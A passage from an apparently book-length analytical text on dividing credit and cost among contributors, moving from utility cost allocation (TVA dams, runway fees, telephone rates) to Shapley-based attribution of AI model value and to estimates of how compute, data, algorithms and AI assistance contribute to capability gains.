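To calculate the Shapley value in AME, Shi and colleagues need a score for training pictures and tuning work without a base model. Tuning requires a model, so they substitute a default, Stable Diffusion 1.5. This choice is the least conspicuous in AME but may be the most important. It means that adding the base model to all the other contributions earns its owner credit for the improvement over Stable Diffusion 1.5, not for making the generated picture possible.

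In an ordinary Shapley calculation with three inputs, the base model loses 1 point for every 3 points that a better default adds to the combined score for data and tuning, and data and tuning gain half a point each. If the default were a newer free model that scored 30 points higher, the base model's owner would lose 10 points even though their work hadn't changed. Without a default, the owner would get much more. The people whose pictures trained the default get nothing in either case, although their work lowers the owner's share.

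The Shapley values for the $100 million model also depend on the defaults. If the developer could fall back on the openly licensed collection instead of free data, the licensed data's Shapley value would drop from $28.3 million to $16.7 million. If the fallback were the rival archive, it would be $10 million.

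## How utility regulators shared joint costs

For an AI model, the worth of each combination of inputs is mostly guesswork. Engineers who plan a dam or a water system can make better estimates, because they can design the smaller project that each group of users would need on its own and estimate its cost. Public utility regulators couldn't follow Thomas's advice to stop allocating, since someone has to pay for the dam. They divide costs among users instead of value among contributors, but the same rules apply. A division of costs is in the core if no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone.

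### Dams on the Tennessee River

The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams that would generate power, control floods and make the river navigable. The founding act required the TVA to divide the cost among these purposes. This is difficult because a single tall dam can serve all three, and most of its cost can't be traced to any one of them. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) gives estimates, based on TVA data, of what each combination of purposes would cost.

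| Purposes served | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Three separate projects would cost $554.4 million, which is $141.9 million more than building them together. The method that grew out of this work and became standard in engineering textbooks is called separable costs–remaining benefits. It starts by charging each purpose its separable cost, which is what the project would save by dropping that purpose. Dropping navigation would save $45.2 million, flood control $33.8 million and power $111.0 million. Those charges leave $222.6 million to divide.

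The method divides this remainder in proportion to each purpose's remaining benefit, which is the cost of providing it alone minus the cost already assigned to it. Navigation would cost $163.5 million alone and has been assigned $45.2 million, so its remaining benefit is $118.3 million. The remaining benefits for flood control and power are $107.1 million and $139.1 million. The method therefore assigns another $72.3 million to navigation, $65.4 million to flood control and $85.0 million to power.

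| Rule | Navigation ($ million) | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |
| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Nucleolus | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |

A division in the core could charge power anywhere between $111 million and $250 million, but the charges under all three rules fall in a much narrower range, between $194 million and $203 million.

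TVA said that it based its allocation on judgment, not on any one formula. The economist Ransmeier, who examined the allocation in 1942, compared this to a "trance method" of valuing utilities. He concluded that TVA had actually used a forerunner of the separable-costs method and then rounded the results. He also proposed that no purpose or pair of purposes should pay more than a separate project for it would cost. Years later, game theorists used this condition to define the core.

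In practice, the method uses a purpose's benefit instead of its stand-alone cost when the benefit is smaller (Berg 1984, *Cost Allocations and Game Theory*). If navigation is worth only $125 million, its charge falls from $117.5 million to $99.7 million, and the charges for flood control and power rise to cover the difference. Engineers can check a cost estimate against drawings and prices, but it's much harder to check a claim about what easier shipping is worth, and the people making the claim will pay less if the number is low.

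A stranger defect is that a cost overrun can lower a division's charge, which gives its manager no reason to prevent it. In a variant that Young works through, the full project costs $515 million and the smaller projects cost the same as before. If the full project then runs over by another $3 million, power's charge falls by $169,000. The overrun adds $3 million to each of the three separable costs, or $9 million in all, which leaves $6 million less to divide by remaining benefits. Power was paying most of that remainder, so its share of the remainder falls by slightly more than the $3 million added to its separable cost.

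The Shapley value divides any such overrun equally, but in the same variant it charges navigation and power a combined $380.1 million, more than the $378.8 million that a project without flood control would cost.

### Runways and telephone lines

Airports have an easier version of the problem, because a runway long enough for a large aircraft also serves every smaller one. Suppose a runway costs $60,000 a year if built for small aircraft, $90,000 for medium and $120,000 for large. The airport has 600 small, 300 medium and 100 large landings a year.

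| Part of the runway | Annual cost | Landings that need it | Cost per landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for small aircraft | $60,000 | 1,000 | $60 |
| Extra for medium aircraft | $30,000 | 400 | $75 |
| Extra for large aircraft | $30,000 | 100 | $300 |

Each landing pays for the parts it needs. The fee is $60 for a small aircraft, $135 for a medium one and $435 for a large one, and together the fees raise exactly $120,000.

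These charges are also the Shapley values if each landing is a separate participant. When the landings are put in random order, the first one pays for at least the small runway. All 1,000 are equally likely to be first, so each pays an average of $60 towards that runway's $60,000 cost. The first of the 400 medium and large landings pays the extra cost for medium aircraft, so those 400 share it equally on average, and the large landings share the remaining cost in the same way. This rule had been proposed for landing charges before anyone noticed its connection to the Shapley value, which Littlechild and Owen (1973) proved in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, later derived the same fees from properties that a rule for sharing runway costs ought to have.

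Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the idea to Birmingham Airport in England, using data for 1968–69. The airport had 13,572 landings by 11 types of aircraft, and the runway cost £117,676 a year. The Viscount 800, a turboprop that made 9,555 of the landings, would pay £5.66 per landing. The Boeing 707, which landed 22 times, would pay £162.24. About £102 of that is for the last stretch of runway, which only the 707 needed. If the 707 had landed twice as often, this part of the fee would have halved.

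The calculation assumes that the runway is rarely busy. Littlechild and Thompson thought this was true of most airports. At a crowded airport, however, a small aircraft can take a landing slot that a large one could have used, so a fee based only on the length of the runway would be far too low for the small aircraft.

In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) calculated rates for an actual organization that bought telephone service in bulk and had to recover the bill from many small users. Because telephone calls are more numerous than aircraft landings, they treated the users as a continuum, which is the setting for Aumann–Shapley prices.

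An invented example shows the difference the continuum makes. Suppose a university rents telephone lines for $10 each and needs 60 during the day but only 40 at night. If each group of callers counts as one participant, daytime callers pay $400 and nighttime callers pay $200 under the Shapley value. Under Aumann–Shapley prices, daytime callers pay the whole $600, because nighttime callers don't add to the cost at any scale. If both groups were a tenth of their size, for example, the university would need six lines by day and four at night, and an extra nighttime call still wouldn't require another line.

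That is a sensible price signal, since the university could save money only by moving daytime calls to the night. But if nighttime demand grew to 61 lines, the entire rental would fall on nighttime callers. If both groups needed exactly 60 lines, the formula wouldn't give a single answer. In *Applied Cost Allocation*, Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016) found that such ties can easily arise when the cost function comes from real data, and suggested that managers rank the services beforehand to decide which should bear more of the cost. In *Cost-of-Service Methods for Intrastate Jurisdictional Telephone Services*, Pollard, Henderson and colleagues (1985) proposed a less abrupt method for telephone companies, which weights the calls in each hour by the probability that it is the busiest of the day.

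### Water for southern Sweden

In a study published in 1982, Young, Norio Okada and Tsuyoshi Hashimoto applied the separable-costs method, the Shapley value and two forms of the nucleolus to a harder case. In the Skåne region of Sweden, 18 municipalities, including Malmö, could either find their own water or share a system. Covering every combination of municipalities would have required 262,143 cost estimates. The researchers grouped neighbors with similar water sources and pipelines into six units, which cut the number to 63. The complete system would cost 83.82 million Swedish crowns.

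| Charge (million crowns) | Separable costs–remaining benefits | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Per-capita nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 | 20.03 |
| Unit H | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 | 12.52 |
| Unit K | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 | 3.94 |
| Unit L | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 | 9.07 |
| Unit M | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 | 18.54 |
| Unit T | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 | 19.71 |
| H, K and L together | 29.80 | 27.69 | 25.67 | 25.53 |
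| Change in K's charge if the total rises by 4 | −0.15 | +0.67 | −0.49 | +0.67 |

H, K and L could build a system for themselves for 27.26 million crowns. The separable-costs method charges them 2.54 million more than that and the Shapley value 0.43 million more, so under either rule they would do better to leave. Both versions of the nucleolus pass this test. (The per-capita version divides each group's surplus by its number of members before comparing groups.)

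The last row shows what happens if the full system costs 4 million crowns more than planned. The separable-costs method and the ordinary nucleolus give K a rebate, while the other two rules divide the overrun equally among the six units.

The per-capita nucleolus therefore passes both tests, but it wouldn't pass a stricter one. Young proved that with five or more participants, no rule can always choose a division in the core when one exists and also guarantee that a rise in any group's cost never lowers the charge to one of its members. He wrote that there is no "method for all seasons", but he still thought the ordinary nucleolus was probably better than the per-capita version because it is consistent. If some participants pay their charges and drop out, applying the rule again to the rest gives the same result.

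### Fully distributed cost and the tests for subsidy

American telephone regulators were more familiar with fully distributed cost, which doesn't require estimates for every combination. The company charges each service the costs that clearly belong to it, then divides the shared costs among the services according to a simple measure of their size. Berg lists three common measures: the amount of each service sold, its directly attributable cost and its revenue.

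Suppose local and long-distance calls use the same equipment, which costs $60 million. Local calls account for 90% of the minutes, $30 million of the $40 million in direct costs and 40% of last year's revenue. Their share of the equipment cost is $54 million by minutes, $45 million by direct cost and $24 million by revenue. Dividing the cost by revenue is circular, because revenue depends on the prices that the regulator is trying to set. If the regulator repeated the calculation each year with the new revenue, and the number of calls stayed the same, local calls' share would rise from $24 million toward $45 million, the same amount as by direct cost.

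None of these measures accounts for whether some customers would be better off with their own system. The economist Gerald Faulhaber provided two tests for this in 1975. Under the stand-alone test, no group of customers should pay more than it would cost to serve them separately. Under the incremental-cost test, no group should pay less than it adds to the total cost. When the charges add up exactly to the total cost, passing either test means passing the other, because if one group pays less than it adds, everyone else pays more than their own system would cost.

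Faulhaber's example is a water company that serves two neighborhoods on each side of its well. The well costs $100, each side's main pipe and pumping station together cost $100, and local distribution costs $100 per neighborhood, for a total of $700. Suppose the company charges the two neighborhoods on one side $120 each and the other two $230 each.

A regulator can miss a subsidy by testing customers one at a time. Each neighborhood pays more than the $100 that the company would save by disconnecting it alone. But the two cheaper neighborhoods together pay only $240, and disconnecting both would save $300, including the cost of their main pipe. The other two subsidize them, paying $460 for a service they could provide for themselves at $400.

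The tests rule out these prices but don't determine the right ones. A single neighborhood could pay anything from $100 to $300, depending on what the others paid. Economists who care most about efficiency would set prices based on demand, whether or not they fell within that range. They would add the largest markups where customers are least likely to cut back, a rule known as Ramsey pricing. In Faulhaber's example, if demand on one side of town is only about 9% less responsive to price than on the other, Ramsey pricing gives the $120 and $230 that fail the test. The prices that discourage the least water use can therefore make one side of town subsidize the other.

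### What commissions used

Few regulators seem to have adopted the Shapley value or its relatives. Berg wrote in 1984 that the use of game theory in the utility industries had been "neither systematic nor widespread". In the same year, Pollard and colleagues asked state commissions how they used cost studies in setting telephone rates. Nineteen replied, and 14 had no explicit policy. Only Kansas prescribed one method, fully distributed cost, as the correct one. In 2016, Bogetoft and colleagues still found few practical applications of Aumann–Shapley prices, although economists had recommended them almost unanimously for decades.

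The practical obstacle was estimating costs. Pollard and colleagues thought this was hard enough for an existing telephone network and "an order of magnitude more difficult" for networks that had never been built. Fully distributed cost requires only the company's accounts, which an auditor can check. Bogetoft and colleagues add that Aumann–Shapley prices divide what an efficient company would spend, and real companies spend more. If a waterworks spends 100 on something it could have done for 80, the prices leave 20 unallocated. One of their proposals would cover this by raising every charge by 25%. They tested their methods on the figures that Denmark's water regulator used in 2011.

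Commissions also had more than one aim. Washington State's commission listed seven criteria for telephone rates, including the cost of service, the effect on customers and whether people could understand the rates. Missouri's commission wanted services that faced competition to contribute as much as practical, and it set the price of basic telephone service last, to raise whatever revenue was still needed. Edward Zajac, who studied American rate cases for a chapter in Young's book, found that the public's ideas of economic injustice sometimes conflict with economists' notions of efficiency and, to some extent, with one another. A formula derived from four axioms was unlikely to satisfy the commissions, the public and economists alike.

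Even a simple method could determine who appeared to be subsidizing whom. In Maine, the Bell company's study found that local service lost money and that in-state long-distance calls and several other services covered part of the shortfall. This was largely because the study assigned the line from each home to the exchange to local service, though long-distance calls use it too. In Kansas, the commission rejected the Bell company's method after seeing it in three successive cases. Based on the study it adopted instead, the commission concluded that customers of the company's monopoly services, both local and long-distance, were subsidizing services that faced competition.

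Electricity regulators have also settled for simple rules. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., divides the cost of its largest new lines using a formula that federal regulators accepted in 2013. The formula charges half of a line's cost in proportion to each area's peak demand and half according to a computer model of which areas will use the line. On a $1 billion line, an area with 10% of the demand and 30% of the modeled use would pay $200 million. If the formula instead gave demand a weight of 40% and modeled use 60%, the area would pay $220 million, and it would be hard to show that either figure was wrong.

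### From runways to models

A developer can use the runway rule to divide a model's cost among the products that use it. Suppose an autocomplete feature needs only a $10 million model, a chatbot needs a $40 million model, and a research assistant needs a $100 million model that can also run the other two products. The developer splits the first $10 million equally among all three products, splits the next $30 million between the chatbot and the research assistant, and charges the last $60 million to the research assistant. The totals are about $3.3 million for autocomplete, $18.3 million for the chatbot and $78.3 million for the research assistant. The developer could also count queries instead of products, much as an airport can count landings, and autocomplete's share would then be larger if people used it far more often.

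Faulhaber's warning about testing customers one at a time also applies to payments for data. If two archives add $10 million to a model's value together but nothing separately, removing either one loses the full $10 million. Paying each owner $8 million therefore looks justified when each archive is tested alone, but the two payments total $16 million, which is more than the pair adds.

The numbers for the rest of the calculation are much harder to get for an AI model than for a utility. A water engineer can estimate the cost of a pipeline for three towns without building it. To find out what a leading model would be worth without its licensed books, a developer would have to train another large model or extrapolate from small ones, and then guess what customers would pay for the result. The regulator also starts with a total it has approved, while AI developers and their suppliers may not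 agree on whether to divide revenue or profit. Meters record how much each utility customer uses, but nobody has a comparable record of how much a model used each book.

The Kansas commission could choose a method and use it to set telephone rates, even if the company preferred another. Payments for training data have mostly come from private deals, so a publisher can refuse to license its archive if it thinks its calculated share is too low, and a developer can look for other text if it thinks the share is too high.

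## Splitting capability gains between compute, data and research

Nobody can directly measure what each input adds to an AI model, but researchers have test scores and rough estimates of training compute for hundreds of models. They have used these to divide improvements in what models can do among the inputs, which is simpler than dividing money.

Chips and ideas have no common unit, so researchers measure ideas by the chips they save. If an older method needs 100 chip-hours to reach a certain test score and a newer one needs 20, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. A lab that adopts the newer method and also buys 10 times as many chips can do what would have taken 50 times as many chips before. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold increase in chips counts as 1 and the fivefold gain from the method counts as 0.7, so compute gets 1/1.7, or 59%, of the credit. These shares are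 the same whether we count chip-hours or chip-days, because a tenfold increase is tenfold in either unit. The logarithmic shares for the sides of a rectangle, by contrast, depended on the unit of length.

In an early study of this kind, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide credit for improvements in programs that recognize objects in photographs. They found that better algorithms were about as important as more compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved roughly every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

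In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They still attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and only 5–40% to algorithms, because developers had increased compute even faster. Over the whole period, compute grew about ten-million-fold and methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are about 7 and 4.3, so algorithms account for 4.3 of the total 11.3, or 38%.

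### A third or nine-tenths?

A larger and more recent study arrives at two very different shares for compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and fitted this formula:

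ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and has no upper limit. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term stands for progress that all developers share. Between the first and last periods, it rose by as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would add. The developer term is the "secret sauce" of the title, and the model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

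Data has no term of its own. Mertens and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. If a developer trains the same model on twice as much text, compute doubles, and any improvement counts toward the compute term. If the developer uses better text instead of more text, any improvement counts toward one of the other three terms. These results therefore don't show data's share, even though data affects all of them.

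Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. Mertens and colleagues attributed 14–34% of the variation to developers' own techniques, 3–10% to shared progress and 32–47% to the individual model, depending on which models they included. But when they divided the score of the best model in each period, compute accounted for 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

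Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose half of 800 models have ten times the compute of the other half, which adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Half of each group also has better fine-tuning, which adds 1.15. Statisticians measure variation by squared distances from the average, so compute and fine-tuning contribute to it in the proportion 0.79² to 1.15², or 0.62 to 1.32. Compute therefore explains 32% of the variation.

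Now a developer releases one more model, with the better fine-tuning and 100,000 times the compute of the smallest models. Compared with a small, badly tuned model, its extra compute raises its log-odds by 3.95 and its better fine-tuning raises them by 1.15, so compute accounts for 77% of its lead. But this is one model among 801, so adding it raises compute's share of the variation across all of them only to 34%.

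The lower figure measures how much compute explains the differences among a long list of models, most of which are mid-sized and whose compute doesn't differ enormously. The higher figure measures how much compute explains the best model's lead. Lewontin's warning about variation applies to the lower figure, which would be zero if all developers used the same amount of compute. The higher figure has the rectangle's problem after all, because measuring the contribution of a single model's compute, unlike that of an increase in compute, requires choosing a starting point. If we compared the top model in the example with one that had ten times the smallest amount of compute, compute's share would be 73% instead of 77%.

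Comparing two top models avoids the need for a starting point. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5. These are 3.7 and 0.9 orders of magnitude, so compute gets 81% of the credit if we leave out the developer and model terms. Mertens and colleagues found that compute alone could account for the entire gain, since GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

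Developers who want a model that takes little compute to train get much more from technique. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% (after adjusting for lucky guesses) fell about 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell almost 8,000-fold. Microsoft got as much from its compute as a small developer would have from 60 times as much, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Some of Microsoft's advantage came from training small models on text written by larger models, and the formula doesn't count the compute used to train the larger ones. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th, so a developer's advantage from its own techniques is not very consistent.

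### Methods that work better at scale

So far, this section has treated a method's gain as a fixed multiplier, the same for a student with one chip as for a company with 100,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). They began with ablations, removing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

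Most components made little difference. Common schedules for adjusting the speed of learning were almost interchangeable, and even the better methods for normalizing signals inside the network or updating its weights gave gains of less than 2x. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7x when they multiplied all the individual gains, but measured only 7.9x when they compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the kind of network developers used before the transformer.

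On a logarithmic scale, the individual gains add up to 1.34 orders of magnitude, more than the combined gain of 0.90. The losses from removing inputs one at a time from the $100 million model also added up to more than the whole. Gundlach and colleagues shrank all the individual gains by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale so that they would add up to the combined gain. A component with a twofold gain by itself would count as about 1.6. This is a reasonable allocation rule, but Thomas would have pointed out that there are others.

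A 7.9-fold gain is also far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues thought the innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of 10, which still leaves the total below 100, so most of the estimated progress seemed to be unaccounted for.

They found much of it by training models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. Extending the trend to 2017 budgets gave a gain of about 77 times. However, the components that developers had added to the transformer since 2017 helped small and large models about equally.

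The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making models bigger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the older rule wastes little compute on small models but a lot on large ones. The gain from the new rule may not belong to research alone, because following it meant training on far more text, and the people who wrote that text could claim some of the credit.

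Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these are 72% and 16% of the total. They left out better data selection because they considered the estimates too uncertain, though it might have contributed up to a factor of 3. Including the full factor would give data 12% of a slightly larger total.

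These totals depend heavily on the trend holding at scales far beyond those tested. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, while the Comma models trained on openly licensed text had 7 billion and were small by commercial standards. Gundlach and colleagues also had to assume that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more certain than the estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

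If that finding is right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over an LSTM doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the advantage would grow by 53% a year even if nobody had improved the algorithms since 2017. Algorithms would appear to improve rapidly when measured against the LSTM but not at all when measured against the 2017 transformer.

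A fixed share for research has the same weakness. The next example also uses invented figures. A new method has a gain of 10 on a small budget and 80 on a budget 1,000 times larger. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match each result.

| Budget | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 times larger | 1,000 | 80,000 |

Going from 1 to 80,000 is an improvement of 4.9 factors of ten. If the budget grows first, compute adds 3 and the method adds 1.9, which is 39% of the total. If the method comes first, it adds 1 and compute adds 3.9, so the method's share is 20%. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the method 30%. If the method's gain had been a factor of 10 at both budgets, its share would have been 25% in either order. Logarithms therefore remove the ambiguity only when a method improves results by the same factor at every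 scale.

A contract that promised researchers 30% based on this calculation would be out of date as soon as the developer bought more chips. The method would also be worth much more to a large lab than to a start-up that read the same paper, even though the same work went into developing it.

### Has research overtaken compute?

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That claim is hard to reconcile with a study in which compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

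Timing explains some of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues' data end less than a year later. Neither of the two top models they compared was a reasoning model, so their frontier figures miss this change. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that methods deserve more of the credit.

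The choice of test seems to matter less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard math problems, shared progress contributed a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, but compute still accounted for 73% of the latest top model's score.

The estimates of compute are a bigger problem. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is nearly 5,000 times as much, or about 4 × 10²⁷, but OpenAI has never published the true figure. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, a factor of ten should be credited to better methods instead of compute, and compute's share of the improvement falls from 81% to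 59%.

Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point because, although it was the best model in the data for the first period, OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute would have grown only about tenfold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The claim that compute accounts for nearly all progress at the frontier depends heavily on these two models and on a guess about one of them.

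People also mean different things by "algorithmic progress", apart from whether they count better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Catch-up is usually faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the earlier model's answers. Estimates of frontier progress, including the one in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, are lower.

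| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Software of frontier models | About 6-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Cheapest model at a given level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

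The last row is the least reliable. Its two figures are the median and weighted average of separate estimates for different levels of capability, and those estimates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter objected that a reliable method wouldn't give such scattered results. The post's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2-fold and 200-fold.

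Even with an agreed rate of algorithmic progress, the share credited to algorithms depends on how quickly developers increase training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6-fold a year and training compute grows 4.1-fold, algorithms get 56% of the credit, but if training compute doubles instead, they get 72%. A company that kept its training runs modest in size could therefore say that algorithms drove most of its progress, even if its researchers had no more good ideas than those at other companies.

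Those researchers also need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the rest of the statement if the chips matter mostly for experiments and less for the final training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this idea to an extreme, with a model that has no term for labor. Methods improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is how good the methods already are, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are constants. The paper uses this form partly because it simplifies the calculation, but anyone who took it literally could credit compute with all algorithmic progress.

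Kaplan knows how much compute Anthropic used, while outside researchers have to guess, so the statement is probably the better guide to Anthropic's recent models. But it covers only what went into training them, not how much compute it took to find the better methods.

### Who sped up Anthropic's research?

METR and Tadepalli disagree about this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main estimate was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the calculation includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models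 could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI so much credit, so outsiders can't check them.

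Tadepalli objects that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute for experiments. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor includes the work that AI does:

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. With the same compute, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each chip is also worth 46% more, because there are more good experiments to run on it. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep buying them until an extra chip adds only as much as it did before. In this formula, that happens when research compute has doubled. Research is then twice as fast, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, and on a logarithmic scale labor gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%.

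This split divides the 80% that METR credited to AI into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The other 20% remains unexplained. These figures come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, which also lists the assumptions that would bring AI's share back to 80%.

Extra compute may get expensive quickly. If the cost of adding a chip rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, a company whose researchers became twice as productive would buy only about 23% more compute. Some increase in cost is likely, because Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute than under its long contracts, and chips used for experiments can't serve customers. But a 2.5-fold increase is harder to believe. If labor and compute are also hard to substitute for each other, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold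 with each doubling.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was slow to adjust, and after a year had made less than a third of the increase in compute that would have been worthwhile. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because leading labs constantly think about where to use their chips.

Labor could also matter more than the formula assumes. Barlark gives the necessary weights as 90% for labor and 10% for compute, although an exponent of 0.8 for labor would be enough in the current formula. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower weight for labor. Under this kind of formula, a company that buys the best mix of inputs spends on each in proportion to its exponent. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent more on compute for research and training in 2025 than on staff and everything else combined. This evidence is imperfect because the compute figure includes final training runs and the work of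 AI agents.

None of these assumptions quite reproduces METR's figure. Under them, AI accounts for 80% of the combined contribution of AI and research compute. If those two account for 80% of the acceleration, AI's share of the total is 64%. AI's share would be 80% only if Anthropic's research compute grew no faster than it would have without AI, or if METR counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect.

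Reports from Anthropic's staff give some support to each side. One researcher described being held back by ideas and compute but "no longer bottlenecked on code", as we would expect if Tadepalli is right. But staff also told Anthropic informally that AI had made them about 12 times more productive. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a similar increase in labor, assuming that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that compute did not grow any faster than before. Methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute contributes to progress too. Under Cotra's assumptions, labor would then have to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier ideas are gone.

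If Anthropic had instead increased research compute 12-fold to match, Tadepalli's formula implies that research would be 12 times as fast, far more than anyone has observed. Harder ideas could explain some of the difference, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, either the staff are greatly exaggerating their productivity or compute has not kept up with it.

How capability gains are split between compute, data and research affects forecasts as well as credit. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the strongest claims about compute holding back AI research must be wrong, because more labor has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute. But if Anthropic increased compute in step with labor, we can learn little from the doubling about what labor could have done without the extra compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates pointed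 in opposite directions, so they don't settle the matter either.

Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates its compute. Quarterly figures for research compute since 2025 would show how fast it grew, but people could still disagree about how to assign credit for compute the company bought only because AI had made it more useful. In the example where AI doubles researchers' productivity, removing the AI also removes the reason to buy the chips, so the whole speed-up disappears. Keeping the AI but holding compute fixed reduces the pace from 2 to 1.46 times what it would be without AI, which removes 54% of the speed-up. The first comparison is relevant to judging how much AI has changed research at Anthropic, and the second to a government's decision about whether to limit research compute.

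## Tracing a model's behavior to pieces of data

Suppose the developer of the $100 million model has agreed to pay 30% of its value for data. The developer still has to divide that $30 million among particular books, articles and websites. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training text affected a model's behavior, so their scores are an obvious basis for the division. Researchers built most of these methods for other purposes, such as finding the source of a wrong answer or choosing what to train on next.

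### Removing one text

The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to retrain the model without one text and see what changes. Doing this for each of a million texts takes a million extra training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the change without retraining.

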